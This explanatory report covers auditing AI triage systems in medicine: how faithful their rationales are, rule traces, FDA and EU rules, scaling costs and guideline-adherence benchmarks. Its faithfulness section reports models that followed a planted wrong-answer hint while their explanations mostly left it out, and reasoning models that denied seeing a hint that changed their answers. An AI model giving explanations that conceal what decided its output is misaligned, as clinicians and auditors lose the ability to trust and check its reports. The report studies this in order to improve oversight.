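The fingerprint is a short string computed from the file, and it changes if anyone edits a single character. It lets a reviewer prove which text was in force, even if an editor has since replaced it. Apart from the fingerprint, a reviewer can recompute only the two entries that the code produced. A human reader has to check the facts, and checking the entry for black material also takes some clinical judgment.

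ALLMTS records an unmentioned finding as false, so an auditor can't tell from its answers alone whether a patient denied a symptom or nobody asked about it. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which describes a system for matching patients to clinical trials, labels each criterion in one of its analyses as met, not met, or deferred because the chart doesn't contain enough evidence. A triage service could log an unmentioned finding as deferred even if its rules then treat the finding as absent.

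### Why a written rationale is weaker evidence

Now suppose a model reads the same note and the guideline, and replies, "Emergency department now, because dark, grainy vomit suggests bleeding." A reviewer can confirm that the note mentions the vomit and that the guideline contains the criterion. But the model might have chosen the emergency department because the patient was 67 and took a blood thinner. If so, a 30-year-old with the same symptom and no medication could get a less urgent recommendation, and a reviewer would find no sign of this problem in the first patient's record.

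Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually determined the output. A rationale can be medically correct and still unfaithful. In *SHIELD*, a system that triages referrals for suspected bone tumours, for example, a fitted classifier reads the radiology report and picks the referral category. A separate language model then receives the report and the chosen category, and is instructed to extract phrases that justify it. The second model had no part in the decision, so its explanation cannot reveal why the classifier made it. The developers say they wanted rationales that resemble clinicians' reasoning and were not trying to explain the classifier's internal workings.

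When one model both decides and explains, researchers have to change the input to test whether the explanation is faithful. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model had to answer in at most five reasoning steps and support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out the material supporting one step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

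They also report that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, which is misleading. They compare the share of wrong answers that removing a step corrected with the share of right answers that it spoiled, but ChatGPT had only 8 wrong answers to correct. Removing steps lowered average accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, so it spoiled more answers than it corrected.

In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong. ChatGPT chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint 51% of the time, while those of the other two almost never did. The hint determined the answer in most of these cases, but someone reading only the explanation would usually not have known about it. The hint was blunt, and a model may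 have taken it as an instruction. Triage notes contain subtler hints, such as "daughter thinks it's anxiety", which the researchers did not test. The order of the answer options, another possible source of bias, had almost no effect.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar removal test on 150 exam questions with six models, most of them small or old by current standards. The researchers had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer, then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The rate was lowest, at 19.2%, for symptoms, which make up most of what a telephone nurse hears. The models agreed with each other on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts, so agreement between two models is not much evidence that either has given the real reason.

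The cited concepts seemed to matter less for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that some findings are redundant. A patient with crushing chest pain, heavy sweating and an abnormal heart tracing needs an emergency department even if the note omits any one of the three. Deleting them one at a time would not change the answer, so the test would count all three as unused, even though a sensible model would have used them all. Easy cases contain the most redundant findings, and models usually get easy cases right.

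Chance may also inflate the figure for wrong answers. The score counts any changed answer as proof that the concept mattered, but a model that answers hard questions inconsistently may change its answer anyway. In the researchers' worked example, deleting "DiGeorge syndrome" changed the answer, even though the printed case never mentions that diagnosis.

A study that removed evidence in bulk found much better faithfulness. *TRIAGE* (2026), despite its name, predicts patients' risk from irregular series of measurements. For 1,000 patients, the researchers erased the measurements that the model's rationale cited and ran the model again. As they erased more, its predictions moved steadily away from the originals, while erasing the same number of measurements at random hardly changed them. When the researchers erased half of the cited evidence and asked for a new rationale, the sentences that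 had relied on it mostly disappeared and the others mostly stayed.

The figures of 10% and 23% therefore probably exaggerate how unfaithful medical rationales are, and faithfulness may vary considerably between systems. An auditor still cannot assume that a particular rationale is faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases outside medicine in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably changed their answers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring methods, concludes that checklists can verify what a model stated but not why, so testing faithfulness requires changing the input.

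Sentinel cited its tie-breaker when it rated the 82-year-old woman with high blood pressure an emergency. Because the tie-breaker is written in the guidelines, an auditor could delete it and rerun her case several times to see whether the rating depended on it. If the rating stayed the same, the tie-breaker was unnecessary, though it might still have been one of several sufficient reasons.

Outsiders can also estimate a model's hidden threshold. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which an auditor asks a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do. From the answers to many cases, the auditor can infer which trade-off between under-triage and over-triage best fits the model's decisions. This estimate describes the model's general tendency but cannot explain its decision about a particular patient.

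Rationales still have some value as evidence because a reviewer can check the facts in them. For example, Sentinel's explanation for the woman who had gained weight showed which earlier weight the agent had used for comparison, which the label "urgent" alone would not have shown.

### What a rule trace proves

A rule trace lists the recorded answers and the rule that turned them into a disposition. It avoids much of the faithfulness problem because the code can use only those answers. If the record contains "yes" for vomiting blood, that answer produced the disposition, whatever led the model to give it. The reviewer then only has to check whether the answer is correct for the patient. If it is, the model's reasons for giving it hardly matter in this case.

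A trace proves only that the code applied the rule to the recorded facts. In the sample record, every step is valid, but the disposition was too low. The man was too dizzy to stand. The nurse had not yet asked him about dizziness, so the note did not mention it and the code treated it as absent. An auditor who reran the code would get the emergency department every time, and only the override would show that something was missing.

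The model can also misread what the note does contain. In one case, TRACE recorded breathing difficulty for a woman who had asked about her unborn baby's lungs. The trace from symptom to emergency was correct, so a reviewer could find the error only by going back to her message. A trace without the source text is therefore much weaker evidence. Quotations speed up the check because a text search can confirm that the quoted words exist, but a person still has to decide whether "dark and grainy" means blood.

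Under-triage, the more dangerous error, also takes longer to audit from a trace than over-triage. Because the first "yes" determines the disposition, a reviewer who suspects that it was too urgent only has to check that answer. A reviewer who suspects that it was not urgent enough has to check every "no" before the "yes", perhaps 30 of them, and most have no quotation to look up.

Finally, a model could form an overall impression that the patient is very ill and then answer the questions to match. The trace would look like the cause of the disposition when it was partly a justification for it. The risk is smaller in TRACE than in ALLMTS because TRACE's model never sees the rules, so it knows less about which answers lead to which disposition.

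### The FDA's test of independent review

In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the United States, explains which software for clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a device. The guidance is not binding, but it sets out how the agency reads the law. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
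2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion covers much of what an auditor would ask. The FDA recommends that software identify its sources (such as guidelines, with their date or version), show how the logic applied to the patient, and point out missing inputs. One of its examples of showing the logic is matching patient data to a guideline's criteria. A rule trace shows this match directly, but it identifies missing inputs only if it distinguishes "no" from "not mentioned".

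Learned scores can also pass, since the guidance accepts statistical modelling and machine learning as a basis for recommendations. They fail when the clinician can't see enough of how the tool was developed or how it reached its result. One of the FDA's examples is a tool trained on 100,000 cases that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because the clinician cannot tell which inputs it used, how its developers separated training from validation data, or which variables influenced the result.

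It remains unsettled whether a language model's rationale is enough for independent review. At a town hall in March, published as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software built on a language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review, which restates the test without applying it. On a lenient reading, a rationale that cites the right guideline and the right findings is enough, because a clinician can use them to judge the recommendation however the model reached it. On a strict reading, the "basis" of a recommendation must be what produced it, and the faithfulness studies give reason to doubt that a rationale shows this. The lenient reading fits the criterion's stated purpose better, but it makes the clinician do the triage again.

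For urgent triage, this debate may not matter. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. People under time pressure also rely too much on automated suggestions. Two of the agency's examples of devices would still be devices even if their criteria were perfectly readable. One is an algorithm that uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. The other is software that uses daily heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure to predict hospital admission for heart failure, which is close to what Sentinel does.

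Software design matters more for slower decisions. The third criterion excludes software that gives a single specific directive. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's examples include software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one care pathway. The same software for acute back pain after an injury would remain under FDA oversight.

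The boundary between time-critical decisions and others is disputed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as "time critical". At the town hall, the FDA official said that an acute care setting does not settle the question by itself, and that a warning about harm within 24 hours is not always time critical. A telephone standard that runs from "call an ambulance" to "home care" covers both kinds of decision, so an exemption for the whole system is hard to claim. Software that gives advice directly to patients meets the definition of a device, however readable its criteria are.

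### Logs, evidence and permission to act

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor the systems. Providers and organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs need not name the criterion behind each decision, so all three designs can comply. The Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions, which a rule trace makes easier to provide. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

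The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, puts more weight on evidence that an agent works. Its October framework is based on the principle that an agent performing clinical functions must be supported by evidence and maintain high-quality performance (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). It then sets out four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. The AMA added a more detailed breakdown of responsibility at the end of the month (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

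On this principle, a learned score with good outcome data could have a stronger claim than a fully traceable standard that nobody has tested on real patients. The AMA's policy on decision support, described in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, also calls for explainability and standards for attributing evidence. Both are easier to meet with written criteria that cite their sources.

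How much a record must contain also depends on what the system may do without asking. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Provides information |
| A1 | Gives advice |
| A2 | Prepares an action that a person must authorise for that case |
| A3 | Acts within set limits without authorisation for each case |
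| A4 | Manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes |

A level applies to a particular task and action within a workflow, so one triage system can have several. If a nurse reads a suggested disposition and decides what to do, that is A1. If the system drafts an ambulance request for the nurse to approve, that is A2, and the record needs to show who approved the request and what they saw. If the system books routine appointments by itself, that is A3. Nobody approves those bookings, so an auditor needs to know which permission covered each one and whether that permission's conditions were met. Liu and Liu propose a document for this purpose that lists a system's permissions and operating conditions, and a safety case that links the system's authority to evidence from the place where it runs.

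The scheme does not favour any of the three designs. The easiest check for code is whether a disposition falls within an agent's permissions, but a permission that depends on the patient's condition is only as reliable as the model's reading of the note. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and say A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. They have not tested whether different assessors would assign the same level to the same system.

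## What makes such a system cheap or costly to extend?

Liu and Liu's proposed safety case needs evidence from each site where a system runs, so someone has to gather that evidence again at every new hospital. Running a language model on more cases at the same hospital costs little, but extending the system to another site or disease requires work that people still do mostly by hand.

### More cases

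Sentinel comes with the most detailed figures. Each reading costs $0.34 on average, so an organisation that receives 1,000 readings a day would pay

$0.34 × 1,000 × 365 = $124,100 a year

which Kim and colleagues round to $124,000. A reading that the agent labels "not an issue" costs $0.26 and an "emergency" costs $0.47, so a programme with sicker patients would pay more. Volume is no obstacle. At 94.5 seconds each, 1,000 readings would take 26 hours one after another, but many copies of the agent can run at once.

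The $124,000 covers only the fee for running the model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out infrastructure, development, maintenance and clinical oversight. It also leaves out the staff who act on the alerts, probably the largest expense. Sentinel labelled 12.6% of the 500 test readings "emergency" and 20.6% "urgent". At 1,000 readings a day, staff would have 332 alerts to follow up. If each contact takes ten minutes and staff time costs $50 an hour, this work would take 55 hours a day and cost about $1 million a year, eight times as much as the model. The true figure would be lower if several alerts concern one patient, and higher if many contacts lead to a visit.

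Whether the agent saves money depends on what it replaces. The fixed thresholds flagged 55.8% of the same readings, which is 226 more per 1,000 than Sentinel flagged. On the same assumptions, following up those extra alerts would cost about $1,880 a day, while the model costs $340 a day.

The saving is less certain if the agent replaces a clinician who looks at every reading. At $50 an hour, $0.34 pays for 24 seconds of work, and the clinicians in the study had median times of 7 to 28 seconds. Kim and colleagues say that Sentinel's coverage would otherwise take multiple full-time employees, but at 28 seconds each, 1,000 readings take one person less than eight hours. The claim is right only if clinicians also have to search the record, which they didn't have to do in the study because they were given a summary of each patient. At three minutes a reading, the work would take 50 hours a day.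 A program that only assembled the same summaries might therefore bring much of the saving, though clinicians using them missed more emergencies than the agent did.

### More sites: moving the data

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) divides a health record into small documents of fixed types. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) gives Patient, Encounter, Observation and MedicationRequest as examples. Each document has its own identifier and can point to others. For example, a blood pressure Observation points to the Patient it describes. Separate hospitals and clinics can share these records through a network called a health information exchange. The Model Context Protocol connects the model to the software that queries the exchange.

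Suppose the agent wants to know whether a patient takes a diuretic. In outline, this happens:

1. The model calls the medications tool with the patient's identifier.
2. The tool's software asks the exchange for that patient's MedicationRequest documents.
3. The exchange returns whatever the connected hospitals and clinics have shared.
4. The software turns the documents into a list and adds it to the prompt.

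A developer connects once to the exchange, so the model doesn't need information about which record system each hospital bought. This largely avoids the "curly braces problem" of the Arden Syntax, in which the data references inside a rule have to be rewritten for each hospital.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the technical barriers to using Sentinel elsewhere are "minimal", since it needs only access to an exchange that supports FHIR. Their study gives this some support, as its patients lived in 25 states and had records in several different systems. A language model can also handle more variation in how records are written than a rule can, because it can recognise "furosemide 40 mg" as a diuretic whether the words appear in a coded field or a doctor's note.

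However, the agent's tool log is evidence against the claim. Kim and colleagues write that the clinical data come entirely through exchanges, but the agent opened a summary from the exchange for only 29% of readings. It looked up recent activity for 92%, programme status for 60% and details of phone calls for 50%. Call logs and enrolment look like AnsibleHealth's own business records. Another organisation would have to build equivalents or run the agent without them, and the study did not test the agent without them.

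FHIR also allows hospitals to record the same fact in different fields or with different codes, and to leave optional fields blank. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) examined a FHIR export covering 10,000 patients and about 1.2 million documents. Only 1.9% of the documents listed an author, and 0.52% recorded how they related to another document. An agent that found two discharge summaries could rarely tell from these fields whether the second replaced the first, or whether a nurse or a cardiologist had written it. The data came from an export rather than an exchange between organisations, but fields left blank in a record would still be blank after it was sent to another hospital.

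Converting a record can lose more. *FHIRconnect* (2025) maps records from openEHR, another health data standard, to FHIR. Eight fields in the openEHR description of a medical procedure have no counterpart in the basic FHIR version, so their data are lost unless a project adds the fields as extensions. Sites differ even within one organisation. *An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data* (2025) found that completeness varied slightly between hospitals in a large health system that used a different data format. The coding systems overlapped so little that the study warns that models may perform worse on unfamiliar codes.

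Missing data are most dangerous for triage when the tool doesn't report that they are missing. Suppose a patient's cardiologist isn't connected to the exchange. The medications tool returns a list without the diuretic the cardiologist prescribed, and a sudden weight gain seems to be the result of a few large meals. If the standard's rules treat a condition that isn't in the data as one the patient doesn't have, the agent answers "no" to "Does the patient have heart failure?" *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for software that summarises records, proposes telling the clinician when allergy data are unavailable, because leaving them out implies that the patient has no allergies. A triage tool could do the same for medications.

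None of these studies measured how often missing data change a triage level, so they don't refute Kim and colleagues, but they make "minimal" hard to accept. Connecting to an exchange may take little work, but somebody has to check which data actually come through at each new site.

Sentinel's claim also covers only reading records. An agent that books appointments must write to the hospital's system as well. In November 2026, Ellipsis Health, which makes a voice agent called Sage, bought Kouper Health, which specialises in two-way connections to record systems (Pennic, 2026, *Ellipsis Health Acquires Kouper Health to Unify Vocal Empathy*). The purchase suggests that these connections are not trivial to build.

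Kim and colleagues also cite ADVOCATE, a programme of the American research agency ARPA-H that funds AI agents for heart care, intended for nationwide use. ARPA-H is also paying for a national consortium, led by Duke University's clinical research institute, DCRI, that will evaluate agents for heart failure care.

### More sites: moving the policy

Hospitals differ in what they can do about a blood pressure of 172/117, even though the reading means the same thing in all of them. Sentinel's one-hour limit for emergencies works only if someone is on duty. A clinic that closes at five would have to relax the limit or hand its evening emergencies to another service.

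Telephone criteria have the same problem. ACCC's *Implementing Telephone Triage Guidelines into Nursing Workflow*, a guide for cancer centres, lists questions for patients with nausea or vomiting. A temperature above 38 °C, or chills, with suspected neutropenia (a shortage of the white cells that fight infection) means going to the emergency department immediately. More than six episodes of vomiting in 24 hours means going to urgent care within a day. A hospital with its own urgent unit for cancer patients might prefer to send the feverish patient there, while a remote clinic might call an ambulance because the drive takes two hours. Some countries don't have urgent care clinics, or call them something else. Each site can keep the question about fever but has to rewrite the destination.

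A standard could reduce this work by stating what the patient needs, such as "blood tests and antibiotics within an hour", though each site would still have to keep its own short list of places that provide it. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, describes software that reads a new cancer patient's chart and works out the right provider and time window for a first appointment. Another hospital could copy the method but would need its own rules, because its doctors and waiting times are different.

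Services also differ in the risks and discomforts they accept. The advanced prompt in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* reflects Australian expectations. It lets routine patients wait up to 12 months and tells the model to be "ruthless" in ignoring pain. That may be defensible for a public clinic with a long queue. A clinic with short waits might see a patient in severe pain sooner, and would count the Australian answer as under-triage. No data format can resolve this disagreement, because both clinics would have the same facts.

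### Duke's triage line

Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations, as Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. In a pilot, the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds, from 75% to 26% according to *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026), which identifies the agent as Sage. Sage collects intake information and filters out nonclinical requests, such as scheduling. It is projected to save 7,200 hours of staff time a year, or about three and a half full-time jobs.

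This is probably the easiest kind of expansion, because one organisation runs all eight sites and can give them the same policy. The risk is in filtering the calls, since deciding that a call isn't clinical is itself a triage decision. A patient on chemotherapy who rings to move an appointment because he has been shivering since breakfast may need the emergency department by ACCC's criteria. Of every 10,000 calls, 4,900 that used to go straight to a nurse no longer do. If one in a hundred of those callers mentioned an urgent symptom in passing, 49 patients would depend on the agent to notice it. Yesil has the same worry about low-grade fevers, and argues that hospitals should track whether urgent symptoms reach a nurse, as well as the hours saved.

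Duke doesn't appear to have published the criteria by which the agent passes a caller to a nurse, though they may well exist in writing. In a press release about a partnership with the triage company Clearstep, Ellipsis Health says Sage can move from conversation into a structured assessment based on Clearstep's protocols. The release doesn't include the protocols or mention Duke, so an outsider can't work out what Sage would do with the shivering patient.

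### More conditions

Buying protocols, as Ellipsis Health did, spares a company the work of writing them. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) describe how clinicians and developers turn medical knowledge into rules, evaluate the rules and then validate them in practice, usually going through each stage several times. TRACE needed 231 rules for mothers and newborns alone. Clinicians have little time for this work because their patients come first.

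A collection of guidelines also becomes harder to extend as it grows. The 314 adult guidelines behind ALLMTS form 49,141 possible pairs. Most pairs never apply to the same caller, but someone adding a guideline on heat exhaustion has to find those that overlap with it, perhaps the ones on dizziness, vomiting and fever, and make sure they don't send the same patient to different places. The model that selects a guideline could also confuse the new title with existing ones.

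Somebody then has to keep the guidelines up to date. If two clinicians each spent four hours a year on each of the 314 guidelines, this would take 2,512 hours a year, more than one full-time job, not counting testing. A publisher can do this work once for all its customers, which is the best reason to license a collection instead of writing one. But the customer pays a fee, accepts limits on who may read the text, and has to wait for the publisher to make changes.

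Sentinel's standard fits on about a page and avoids most of this. Adding glucose meters might take one paragraph and one new tool. But the work moves from writing to testing, because nobody can tell from a page of definitions what the agent will do with a particular glucose reading. Only 24 of the 500 readings in Sentinel's main test were emergencies according to most of the clinicians. At that rate, a test with 100 emergencies would need about 2,080 readings, and about 6,250 ratings if three clinicians judged each one. Detailed guidelines take more work to write, but an editor can test them one question at a time.

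### Rules written by a model

A language model could perhaps write the first draft of the triage rules. Sivasothy and colleagues tested this against PiMS, a system that monitored COVID-19 patients. Emergency, trauma and infectious disease clinicians with over 80 years of combined experience had written its rules, and two hospitals had used them. Patients reported their symptoms and vital signs three to five times a day, and the rules labelled each report red (high risk), amber, green (low risk) or uncertain. Nurses could override the label. The data cover 109 patients and 3,277 labels.

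The researchers asked several models to write equivalent rules in Python, using up to six styles of prompt and repeating each experiment ten times. When the prompt didn't say which variables PiMS used, the models' rules screened people for possible COVID-19 instead of triaging patients who had it. When the prompt supplied the variables and their scales, the rules agreed with PiMS on 31.6% to 70.7% of labels on average, depending on the model and prompt. The best result from a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering, was 81.7%, which leaves about 600 of the 3,277 labels different. The reasoning models' rule sets contained 3 to 94 rules, compared with 41 in PiMS.

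These scores measure agreement with one team's policy, which the models had never seen. Some of the differences may be reasonable alternatives, and a rule that disagreed with PiMS could even have been right about the patient. The models are also old, and newer ones would probably do better. Sivasothy and colleagues conclude that a model can supply a usable first draft and save clinicians some rounds of revision. That is plausible, but they evaluated the rules without measuring how much time clinicians saved. A clinician who has to find the faulty 18% in a tidy-looking program may not finish sooner than one who writes the rules from scratch.

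### Better text and cheaper models

The rheumatology study suggests that good criteria can make up for a weaker model. It tested 23 models on 20 invented referrals, three times with each prompt. Larger and more expensive models tended to be more accurate with the simple prompt, but the weaker models caught up when given the advanced prompt. The variance in accuracy between models fell 5.3-fold, from 0.014 to 0.003, which means the standard deviation fell from about 12 percentage points to 5 or 6.

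To credit this to written criteria, one has to know how much of the advanced prompt consists of them. It has about 205 words:

| Part of the advanced prompt | Words | In the simple prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Role and task | 22 | Yes |
| Names of the categories and their maximum waits | 18 | Yes |
| Consider each category and choose the longest safe wait | 20 | Yes |
| Aim for the longest wait without death or damage to a vital organ | 20 | No |
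| Ignore pain and psychological or social effects | 20 | No |
| Examples of conditions for the categories | 70 | No |
| Reason step by step and use a scratchpad | 21 | No |
| Give the category and a brief reason | 14 | Category only |

The examples make up about a third of the prompt and half of the 140 words it adds to the simple prompt. The aim and the instruction to ignore pain should also count as criteria, which brings the criteria to 110 of the 140 added words. The criteria are still thin, with one example for "Urgent" and none for "Hyper-Urgent".

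Word counts don't show which part of the prompt had the effect, but 17 of the 20 test referrals shared a broad diagnosis or concept with one of its examples. For five referrals, the closest example pointed to the wrong category, so copying that example's label could not have produced a perfect score, though it would have helped with many of the others. The prompt's contents fit the study's explanation that a model with the simple prompt has to supply the triage policy itself, and that larger models are better at guessing it.

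The levelling is less complete than it sounds. The best models matched the experts on 18 of the 20 referrals, which left them little room to improve while the others caught up. For eight referrals, the experts accepted either of two neighbouring categories. The correlation between price and accuracy was no longer statistically significant with the advanced prompt, but its confidence interval runs from −0.35 to 0.53, so a moderate correlation could remain.

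A cheaper model would also save less than its price suggests. If contacting a patient costs $8.33 (ten minutes at $50 an hour), one extra alert cancels the model fees saved on 24 of Sentinel's readings. Even a free model would lose money if it raised the share of readings flagged for prompt action from 33.2% to more than about 37.3%. A cheaper model could also miss more patients. In the rheumatology study, some models, including otherwise strong ones, still under-triaged referrals with the advanced prompt. A hospital that changes models to save money therefore has to repeat its safety tests, even if the standard stays the same.

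## How often does a model depart from the standard it was given?

A hospital that replaces one model with another keeps its written standard, but the new model may follow that standard more or less closely than the old one did. Suppose a clinic's standard has a single rule for breathless adults. Anyone with an oxygen saturation below 92% goes to the emergency department, and everyone else sees a doctor within 24 hours. A nurse's note gives a saturation of 90% and a pulse of 96. The patient should go to the emergency department, but a model can depart from the standard in four ways:

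| Departure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Unapplied rule | Reads the 90% correctly and has the rule in its prompt, but still chooses the appointment |
| Misread fact | Takes 96 for the saturation and applies the rule correctly to that number |
| Invented option | Sends the patient to a same-day breathing clinic that does not exist |
| Outside consideration | Chooses the appointment because the patient saw a doctor last week, which has no place in the standard |

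Different departures need different remedies. If code applies the rule, the model can't fail to apply it and has much less room to weigh outside considerations. A fixed list of dispositions keeps the model from inventing options. Neither remedy helps if the model misreads 90 as 96. It is also hard to tell whether a model failed to apply the rule or weighed an outside consideration, because both lead to the same wrong appointment and the model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what decided the case.

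A model can reach the correct disposition without following the standard. For example, a model that ignores oxygen saturation and sends every breathless patient to the emergency department would get this case right.

### Knowing a guideline and following one

Many tests of "guideline adherence" measure what a model remembers from training. The largest is CPGBench. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and built a conversation around each one. Eight models then did two tasks. In the detection task, a model had to identify the recommendation in a conversation that contained it. In the adherence task, it had to continue a conversation in which the recommendation applied, and another model judged whether the reply followed the recommendation.

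The models detected 71% to 90% of the recommendations but followed only 22% to 63%. GPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B both detected 79%, but GPT-5 followed 63% and Llama 22%. Tan and colleagues conclude that knowing a guideline is very different from being able to apply it. Some of the gap may come from the tasks, since recognising advice already on the page is easier than producing it unprompted.

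The models did not receive the text of any guideline, so these figures don't show how often a model departs from a standard it was given. A model that failed to follow a Canadian recommendation may never have learned it. The models are also old, released between April 2024 and August 2025. However, they could give the title of the right guideline for only 4% to 30% of the recommendations, which matters for prompts that name a standard without including its text.

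*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives models the text of a guideline and tests whether they follow it. Its benchmark, MEGA-CDP, starts from 2,274 guidelines in English and Chinese. GPT-5.2 turned each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions, then wrote an invented patient case for each path through the tree. The test uses 7,458 of these cases, from 440 guidelines. In one version, the model also gets the whole case and must write out its steps and conclusion. In the other, it has to interview a simulated patient, one question at a time.

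The table shows four of the 16 models. The last column measures how far each model's written steps departed from the guideline's path when the model had the whole case, so a lower number is better.

| Model | Right conclusion, whole case | Right conclusion, interview | Path cost, whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 75.8% | 26.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 28.7% | 44.6% |
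| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 23.7% | 28.4% |

Even the best models reached the wrong conclusion in about a quarter of cases, although the prompt contained everything they needed. A small error rate at each step could produce this result. The median path has six conditions, so a model that judged each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would reach the right conclusion in 0.95^6, or about 74%, of cases.

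To calculate the path cost, another model scores how well each of the tested model's steps matches each step in the guideline's path. An algorithm then lines up the two sequences without changing their order and averages the mismatches:

path cost = (1/K) × Σ (1 − match score)

Here K is the number of pairs in the alignment. If the path has three steps and the model skips the middle one but gets the other two exactly right, the cost is 1/3. GPT-5.4's steps were closest to the guidelines, yet it reached the right conclusion less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3-235B. In one interview, Claude left out some steps, added others and reversed the order of some, but still reached the right decision.

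Changing the order of steps can be harmless in a treatment guideline, but it is more serious in a telephone protocol, where the order of the questions determines the disposition. A model that asks about home care first may stop before it asks whether the patient needs an ambulance.

The interviews were much harder for every model. Some failures were due to format, since GPT-5.4 completed only 75% of its interviews in the required form. Format cannot explain Claude's results, because it completed 99% and its accuracy still fell by 30 percentage points. A triage agent that talks to patients should therefore not be judged by its score on finished notes.

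### Newer models and shorter texts

Newer models have done better. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of Google's Gemini models on 3,200 invented cases generated from *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference work with a long article on each condition. The models had to write management plans, which are broader than triage decisions.

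The newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote a plan that followed the standard in 83.1% of cases when it had no text. With only the relevant section of the article on the patient's condition, it did so in 96.2%, so it departed from the standard in 3.8%. Every model did worse with the full article than with that section. A full article covers many kinds of patient and several lines of treatment, and Bergamaschi and colleagues think these alternatives distract the model.

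These scores are not comparable with those from MEGA-CDP. A plan counted as adherent if it matched the reference work or was an acceptable alternative, such as an equivalent drug of the same class. Gemini 3.8 Flash also graded the plans. Its grades exactly matched physicians' grades for 89% of 200 plans, so the 3.8% departure rate is well below the 11% rate of disagreement between the grader and the physicians.

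In some of the remaining departures, the model only omitted secondary details, and the grader was strict about these omissions. Others would matter more for triage, such as when a model hedged about an action that the text required immediately or let a striking symptom outweigh an explicit numerical cut-off. In the second case, as in the breathlessness example, the model failed to apply a rule, and triage standards contain many numerical cut-offs.

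Departures were also common where a local standard differs from usual practice. The researchers wrote 731 pairs of cases in which the correct answer depends on a difference between the American and international editions of the reference work. Even with the full article from the right edition, the seven models averaged only 82.4% on the American cases and 77.0% on the international ones. They did worse with the wrong edition than with no text, so they do follow what they are given. But a hospital that writes its own standard because its practice is unusual cannot assume that the headline figure of 3.8% will apply.

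All of this assumes the model has the right text. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had to choose up to five articles by title, it included the right one for 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of cases in which the diagnosis was still open. Triage is closer to the open-diagnosis cases, because callers report symptoms rather than diagnoses. Guidelines organised by complaint, like those Janiszewski and colleagues use, should make the search easier.

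### Misapplied rules or misread facts?

A model could reach a wrong conclusion in these tests by failing to apply a rule or by misreading a fact. Lu and colleagues tried to separate these two errors with MedDEx, their system for choosing treatments, in which code applies the guideline.

One of their cases shows the division of labour. The record describes a lung tumour of 1.8 cm that surgeons have already removed, cancer in one of two lymph nodes, and a mutation in a gene called EGFR. MedDEx handles it in four steps:

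1. The model enters these facts in fixed fields, such as "resected: yes".
2. Code computes the stage of the cancer from the size of the tumour, the lymph nodes and any spread.
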